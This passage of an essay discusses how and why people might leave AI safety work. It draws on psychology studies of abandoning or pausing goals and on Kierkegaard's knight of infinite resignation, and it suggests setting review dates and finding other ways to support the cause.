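Leaving the cause means giving up AI safety as one's work. Nanda has said he would leave if he stopped believing that his work directly reduced the risks. Someone may also leave because she can do more good elsewhere, because the work is damaging her health, or because she wants to spend the coming years with her children. She doesn't have to prove that humanity is doomed to justify leaving. If she thinks she does, she may raise her estimate of p(doom) to give herself permission.

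A person's reasons for giving up a goal may affect how well she lets go of it. Kappes and Schattke describe two studies in which people who abandoned a goal out of shame or pressure made less progress in letting it go, and had more doubts about their decision, than people who left because the goal no longer reflected their values. Colleagues who shame her for leaving or staying are therefore unlikely to help her settle the matter.

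Researchers who love the work may find it harder to stop thinking about it. In a laboratory study that Kappes and Schattke discuss, people who had pursued an unattainable goal for its own sake had more trouble letting go of it mentally, even after they had stopped trying. But people who noticed early that they couldn't reach the goal were more likely to put effort into another one. This is a reason to hold the first review after a few months rather than several years.

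Taking a break is less final than quitting. In an experiment by Zita Mayer and Alexandra Freund, people had to set aside one of two conflicting goals. Those who did so temporarily felt less regret than those who dropped the goal for good, though some of the temporary group never went back to it. But another study, during the COVID-19 pandemic, found more stress, depression and anxiety among people with a larger share of "frozen" goals, which they had stopped pursuing but still cared about. It is unclear which caused which, and many of those people had to stop because of the pandemic. Someone who chooses to take six months off and sets a date for deciding whether to return may avoid the worst of that distress.

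A person who leaves the cause will probably still want humanity to survive. Commenters on *A Way To Be Okay* discussed Kierkegaard's story of a man who loves a princess he can never marry. One kind of man calls his love foolish and settles for a rich brewer's widow, which a commenter compared to "becoming dead". Kierkegaard's "knight of infinite resignation" accepts that he won't marry the princess but goes on loving her. In a postscript, Sabien says that he had been wrong and that people should be prepared to become such knights. His own habit is to look for another way to serve the deeper value when one turns out to be impossible.

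The research on frozen goals suggests that the knight may suffer for his loyalty, and the research on re-engagement supports Sabien's habit. Someone who leaves AI safety but still cares about it could give money, mentor a student or write to her representatives a few times a year. She could also hand over her notes, including those on failed experiments, so that nobody has to repeat them.

She may want to set one more review date, perhaps a year after she leaves. The facts that made her leave can change, as they did for anyone who left in 2022 because they thought no powerful person would ever consider slowing AI down. If the facts haven't changed, she can carry on with whatever she is doing by then.
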